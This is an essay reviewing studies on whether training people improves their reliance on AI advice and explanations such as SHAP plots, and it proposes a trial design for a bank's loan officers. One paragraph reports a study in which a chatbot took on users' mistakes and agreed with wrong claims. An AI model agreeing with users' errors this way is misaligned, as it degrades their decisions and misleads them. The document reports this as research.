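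Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested descriptions of SHAP values on language models instead of people. Two models wrote texts about 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use, then acted as readers and answered questions, such as how far off a forecast was. They got that question right 45% of the time without text, 48% with the right text and 46% with a text about a different week. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right text and to 3.90 with the wrong one, although the second increase was not quite statistically significant. Solved examples that included text did not reliably prepare the models for new cases either.

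The researchers then put false consumption figures into the forecasting model. The language models flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without text, but only 15% with text. The texts had described the false figures as if they made sense. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily reassured, but results from language models can't show whether loan officers would be. The experiment is mainly useful as a design that a bank could repeat with its own staff. Half of them would read a fluent paragraph about an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, the other half would see only the plot, and the bank would count how many in each half noticed the error.

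### What a few fixed sentences could do

Text does have one clear advantage, which is that it can state things a SHAP plot leaves out. For the invented applicant, a bank could display this:

> The model estimates this applicant's risk at 60%, compared with an average of 30%. High debt and a missed payment both raised the estimate. If the debt were not high and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 20% and the model would recommend approval. The debt record is a month old. The model has no information on whether the applicant has a job.

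An ordinary program could produce these sentences without a language model, by filling in the numbers from two runs of the credit model. Because the wording is fixed, the program can't add a remark about gambling. The sentences answer the question about clearing the debt, which someone reading a plot would tend to get wrong, and they make it hard to mistake the base value for the applicant's own risk. An officer who had them would need much less guided reading.

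She would still need the rest of the training. She can learn from the sentences that the debt record is a month old, but she has to connect this with the letter on her desk that says the applicant repaid the debt last week. She also has to read the sentences on her two-hundredth application, after seeing the same wording 199 times. Practice on cases with known errors is meant to prepare her for that moment, and a bank could run it with the sentences on the screen instead of the plot.

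## Experiments that test the training itself

A course on reading explanations is worth the working hours it takes only if trained staff then make better decisions than untrained staff who see the same screen. Participants in the experiments that come closest to testing this were mostly school pupils or people recruited online. Some experiments taught them about AI in general, while others taught the task, the model's errors or how to use one kind of explanation.

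### Better judgement or less trust

A course that warns people about a model's mistakes can lower over-reliance by helping them tell which advice is wrong, or by making them follow all advice less often. The second effect is a problem for a bank because most of its model's advice is right, so staff would also reject correct advice.

Suppose loan officers judge 100 closed applications with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. They can only approve or refuse, so an officer who rejects correct advice always makes an error. The table shows invented results before a training course, and after it for two effects the course might have.

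| | Before the course | After: less trust | After: better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Follow wrong advice | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Correct when the advice is right | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Correct when the advice is wrong | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct overall | 80 | 68 | 84 |

Over-reliance falls from 60% to 40% whether a course lowers the officers' trust or improves their judgement, so both courses would score the same on a test that contained only wrong advice. But lower trust leads to 12 fewer correct decisions in 100 for the bank, while better judgement leads to four more. With over-reliance at 40%, the officers have to follow at least 85% of the right advice to get back to 80 correct decisions in 100.

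The gap between how often the officers follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice gives a rough way to tell better judgement from a general fall in trust. Before the course, the gap is 30 percentage points. It stays at 30 if the officers simply trust all advice less, and widens to 50 if their judgement improves.

### Teaching about AI in general

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text described ChatGPT and its strengths, and took an average of 0.9 minutes to read. The other text also explained how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes, and took an average of 4.3 minutes. The pupils then did eight mathematical puzzles. For each puzzle,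 they saw a real answer from ChatGPT, which was wrong half the time, and decided whether to use it. The analysis covers 36 pupils.

| | Control text (17 pupils) | AI literacy text (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Gap | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The pupils who learned about AI rejected ChatGPT's right answers significantly more often than the control group did (p = 0.025). They followed its wrong answers slightly less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers narrowed, so if anything they got worse at telling the two apart. They made the right choice about whether to follow ChatGPT 57.2% of the time, against 62.5% for the control group. If ChatGPT had been right about 80% of the puzzles, the same rates of following right and wrong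 answers would have given 60.8% for the taught pupils and 73.5% for the control group.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But their sample is too small to rule out such a reduction. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the data fit anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. They also excluded five pupils who had read the AI literacy text in under 30 seconds, so the remaining trained pupils may have been more careful readers, on average, than the control group.

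Pupils' responses to one puzzle suggest that many barely read what ChatGPT had written. Its working included an object that weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted the result. The trained pupils spent no longer on their decisions than the others. Taking longer might not have been enough, because pupils who spent more time on wrong answers tended to reject them more often, but the same was true of right answers.

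Other trials of short texts had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of correct advice. Readers therefore judged the advice better and didn't just trust it less. Puppart and Aru's own text took about as long to read, so length doesn't explain the difference in results. They suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments. The difference could also be due to chance, because their study had only 36 pupils.

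A more recent and more encouraging paper, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), reports that teaching students AI literacy improved how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

Chatbots also raise a problem that fixed credit scores don't, because their answers can change in response to a user's mistakes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied conversations in which a chatbot adopted its users' mistakes. This made its advice worse, and the users then did worse on the task. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts made the chatbot less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, but their errors still got into its replies. A loan officer who wrongly tells a chatbot that clearing the debt would lower the applicant's risk by 17.5 points, and asks it to confirm this, may get agreement instead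 of a correction.

### Teaching the task

Someone who knows a task well can spot a wrong answer without knowing anything about the model. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to give people such knowledge by teaching them patterns that a model had learned for telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model was 86% accurate.

In the first experiment, 480 people recruited online each judged whether 20 reviews were genuine or fake, without help from the model. Eighty had no training, and the rest had one of five short tutorials. One tutorial was a list of rules, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room. Three used ten example reviews, chosen differently for each tutorial. People guessed whether each example was genuine, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had counted most in the model's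 answer, in red for fake and green for genuine. The last tutorial combined rules and examples.

After a tutorial, people judged about 60% of the reviews correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the groups given rules or randomly picked examples. Whether people had training accounted for about 3% of the variation in their scores.

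People's opinions of the tutorials were again a poor indicator of how much the tutorials helped. Around 90% of those who had both rules and examples found their tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but their scores were not significantly better than those of untrained people (p = 0.10). People rated the randomly picked examples significantly less useful, although these produced the clearest improvement.

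Before the experiment, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students use the tutorials and asked them to think aloud. Seven of the 12 who saw examples memorised words or matched patterns. One reasoned that "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were puzzled about why the model counted certain words as signs of a fake, and made up reasons to help themselves remember. A loan officer who learns from a series of SHAP plots that a short time at an address raises the risk could also make up a reason and repeat it to an applicant.

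In a second experiment, another 480 people all took the combined tutorial and then got different kinds of help, or none. Accuracy was about 60% without help and about 70% with red and green highlights. Highlights in a single colour, which showed that a word mattered but not in which direction, did not significantly change accuracy. Adding the model's answer to the red and green highlights made no significant difference either, perhaps because a review covered in red words already shows what that answer is.

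Everyone in the second experiment had training, so it can't show whether training helped people use the highlights. Lai and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier study that used almost no training, and found that people's best performance was about the same. This suggests that the tutorial added little once people could see the model's help, although comparing separate experiments gives only rough evidence.

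A third experiment compared this simple model with a more complex one that was 91% accurate. Tutorials helped with both models, but people did better when the tutorials and explanations came from the simple one. A bank that wants its staff to learn from a model may therefore have to weigh a few points of accuracy against patterns that staff can understand.

These tutorials were unlikely to teach people to catch the model's mistakes. The model had classified all ten selected examples correctly, so the tutorials showed none of its errors. The experiments also measured overall accuracy without separating the cases the model got right from those it got wrong.

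### Teaching people how good they are at the task

People who overestimate their ability at a task may reject good advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested a tutorial meant to correct this. The 249 participants, recruited online, answered multiple-choice questions about logical arguments. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right on four questions in six.

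Everyone answered six questions, then four more, then a final six. For the tutorial groups, the middle four came with the correct answer and an explanation of why the person's own choice was wrong. The other groups answered the same four without feedback. The researchers also varied whether people saw an explanation of the AI's advice, in the form of highlighted phrases, which gave four groups:

| | No explanation of the advice | Highlighted phrases |
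|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the middle four | group 1 | group 2 |
| Feedback on the middle four | group 3 | group 4 |

A design like this can separate the effect of teaching from the effect of the explanation, and show whether people need teaching before an explanation helps them. The highlighted phrases had no clear benefit. The tutorial made people much better at estimating how many questions they had answered correctly, but it had no significant overall effect on appropriate reliance or accuracy.

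The training may have helped some people and harmed others. People who had overestimated their scores relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, but those who had underestimated their scores relied on it less appropriately and got fewer questions right. He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators learned how good they were and then decided they were better than the AI.

Luck could produce much the same pattern, as it may have done among the HR managers whose first scores were unusually low. People who scored below their estimate may have had bad luck and would tend to do better on the next six questions even without the tutorial, while those who scored above it would tend to do worse. He and colleagues analysed the tutorial by comparing people before and after it, so some of the apparent help and harm may be due to luck.

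Earlier work also suggests that a course helps only some people. Chiang and Yin (2022) concluded in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* that tutorials in appropriate forms "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately" (quoted by He and colleagues). An employer who looks only at a course's average result could miss a group of staff whose decisions it made worse.

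### Teaching the model's errors

Learning when a model fails should be more useful than learning that it sometimes does. In an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021), people read a short warning that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. This significantly reduced over-reliance. A lender might similarly warn its loan officers that it trained its model on salaried employees, so they should doubt its scores more for self-employed applicants. The officers could then keep following the model for everyone else.

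He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested a more demanding method, in which people learned by correcting the AI. Participants again tried to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was 80% accurate. LIME, a feature attribution method, highlighted the ten words in each review that most influenced the AI's advice. The 234 participants, recruited online, judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten.

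On the middle eight reviews, the 177 people in the training groups did "debugging" exercises, in which they decided whether the AI's advice was right and changed any highlight they thought was wrong, for instance from "deceptive" to "neutral". They then learned whether the advice had been right and which highlights they should have changed. The other 57 people judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

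The table gives the trained groups' results. The last two rows cover only reviews on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Wrong at first, then followed right advice | 38% | 30% |
| Right at first, then resisted wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant. After the training, people followed correct advice less often and were no better at resisting wrong advice. They would have reached 80% accuracy by always copying the AI.

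The training may not have caused the fall, though. When He and colleagues compared the changes in all four groups, including the one without training, they found no significant difference. People may have become tired, since the session took 51 minutes on average. The trial therefore provides no evidence that debugging helps and only weak evidence that it does harm.

The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews, compared with a fifth of the others, which could make people expect too many errors. He and colleagues chose this rate to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how accurate the AI was. Participants already expected too many errors before the training, when they thought the AI had been right on six reviews in ten, and their estimates hardly changed afterwards. They may have needed to be told the AI's true accuracy, which the training left out.

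The feedback on the highlights had a more basic flaw. The researchers had corrected the highlights by hand, following written rules about what fake reviews look like. If LIME marked "hotel" as a sign of a fake, the feedback told people that the word is usually neutral. But the AI may have counted "hotel" as a sign of a fake, in which case the highlight accurately showed the AI's mistake.

A loan officer needs to distinguish a faulty explanation from an accurate explanation of a faulty model. If a SHAP plot shows that a higher income raised the predicted risk, she should not redraw the bar to match common sense, because it may be the only sign on her screen that the model has learned something false. Training that teaches staff to treat every strange explanation as faulty could cause them to miss the model errors it is meant to help them find.

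### Practice with the explanation itself

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether people can learn to use an explanation through practice. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree a series of line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. Each graph rose and fell at random, with a peak (class A) or a dip (class B) added to a short stretch of it. The random movements were about as large as the added peak or dip, so people could hardly tell where to look without help.

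A coloured band, or heatmap, marked the part of the graph that had supposedly decided the class. Both classes had the same kind of band, so people had to look at the line inside it and work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a dip meant B. They practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answer for another 20 without feedback. Half finished the whole study in about 12 minutes or less.

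Baer and colleagues randomly assigned people to heatmaps of different accuracy. The band in the most accurate version covered the stretch that mattered. They shifted the band sideways in the other versions so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch.

| Overlap | Predictions correct on the test | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
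| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Practice seems to have worked quickly for the group shown accurate heatmaps. By the seventh practice graph, its average was reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The averages of the other three groups never clearly rose above 50% during practice.

Even with accurate heatmaps, fewer than half the people learned to use them well. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test graphs right, a score that guessing would produce about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others scored close to chance. The 69% average therefore describes few people, and an employer giving a similar test would do better to identify staff who need more help than to report a class average.

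Predicting the AI's answers and explaining how it reached them were also separate skills. Of the 23 people who predicted well, only 12 could say that the AI looked at peaks and dips. Nine described the wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Across the whole study, when asked what the AI had used, 23 people described only the coloured band and not the line underneath. A loan officer would make the same mistake by reporting that "the model looked at the long red bar".

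People given less accurate heatmaps mostly failed to learn. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 test graphs right, and the two groups did about equally badly. The 85% group had a lower average than the group with accurate heatmaps, but the difference could be due to chance. Explanations seem to stop being useful at some accuracy between 100% and 70%, at least in this task.

People with faulty heatmaps often did not realise how little they had learned. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group and 59% in the group with accurate heatmaps. On a feedback form at the end of a course, people who had learned something would report modestly higher satisfaction than people who were close to guessing.

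A bank can't apply these percentages to its SHAP plots. Seventy percent overlap on a line graph has no obvious equivalent for a list of inputs such as debt and income, and loan officers already know about borrowing, whereas nobody could have prior knowledge of these invented graphs. The finding still gives a bank a reason to check its explanations before it pays to teach staff to read them. Software often calculates SHAP values with shortcuts that ignore how inputs are related. If the resulting plots are badly wrong about the model, more practice with them may teach staff very little.

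The experiment also doesn't establish whether practice helped, because everyone practised and there was no untrained group for comparison. The AI was always right, so nobody had a chance to catch a mistake.

### A trial that would answer the question

The table lists the trials whose teaching was described in most detail. All of them tested people in the same session as the teaching.

| Trial | People | What they learned | Amount of teaching | Explanation shown |
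|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school pupils | AI in general | about 4 minutes of reading | none |
| Lai and colleagues, first experiment | 480 online | the task | rules, ten examples or both | coloured words, in the tutorials with examples |
| He and colleagues, 2023 | 249 online | the task and their own mistakes | four questions | highlighted phrases, for half |
| He and colleagues, 2024 | 234 online | the AI's errors | eight reviews | LIME highlights |
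| Baer and colleagues | 200 online | how to use a heatmap | 20 graphs | heatmaps |

None of the five experiments taught people to read SHAP plots, counterfactuals or reason codes, and none tested professionals on their own work. Like a SHAP plot, the highlights and heatmaps show what counted, but they have no base value, running total or log-odds scale to misread. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a bank would gain from an hour of training on waterfall plots.

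A better trial would combine the four-group design of the 2023 experiment with a course on the explanation itself. A bank could randomly assign half its loan officers to a course on reading SHAP plots. The other half would spend the same time on something useful but unrelated, such as checking documents, so that extra attention alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Half of each group, chosen at random, would then see the score with a plot, and the rest would see only the score.

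All the officers then judge closed applications, a few of which contain a planted error, such as another customer's missed payment. The table shows invented results for the share of these errors they catch.

| | Score alone | Score and plot |
|---|---|---|
| Course on documents | 10% | 20% |
| Course on plots | 10% | 30% |

Here the course on plots adds 10 percentage points when officers can see a plot and nothing when they can't. The bank could conclude that the course helped officers use the plot to catch errors. If the course had instead raised both figures by 10 points, to 20% without the plot and 30% with it, it would probably have made officers more careful in general, and the bank could get the same benefit from a course that doesn't cover SHAP.

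Most cases should contain no planted error, and the bank needs to report the results for those cases separately. If trained officers catch 10 percentage points more errors but also reject correct advice 10 percentage points more often, the course has only lowered their trust in the model. The trial should also include errors that the plot cannot reveal, such as a job loss that appears in the applicant's letter but not among the model's inputs. The course should not change how often officers catch these errors. If trained officers miss more of them than officers who did not take the course, the plots may be giving them false confidence.

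The choice of errors largely determines how big the trial must be. With the invented results above, a bank would need about 430 planted errors in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the course's effect at the usual threshold for significance. That is 22 officers per group if each judges 20 errors. If the bank instead planted errors without checking what the plots show, and the plots revealed only 30% of them while every group caught 10% of the rest, it would need about 3,700 errors per group. Both figures are too low in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

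Testing each officer on twenty planted errors also takes a lot of time. If one case in ten contains an error, each officer has to judge 200 cases, which takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes per case. The bank could spread the cases over several weeks of normal work, or use a higher error rate and accept that officers may become more suspicious than usual.

Officers in the same office will talk about what they learned, so the bank may have to assign whole branches to a course instead of individuals. The experiment would then need more participants, because people in one branch tend to decide alike. A short test of plot reading before and after the course would show where any failure occurred. If officers read the plots better but caught no more errors, further lessons on the plot would be unlikely to help, and the bank should look at whether officers open the plot and whether it contains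 anything they can check.

The bank should repeat the test with new cases after about three months, without a refresher, to see whether any improvement lasts. By then the officers will have seen hundreds of ordinary plots, most of them accompanying good advice, and may have stopped looking at them closely.
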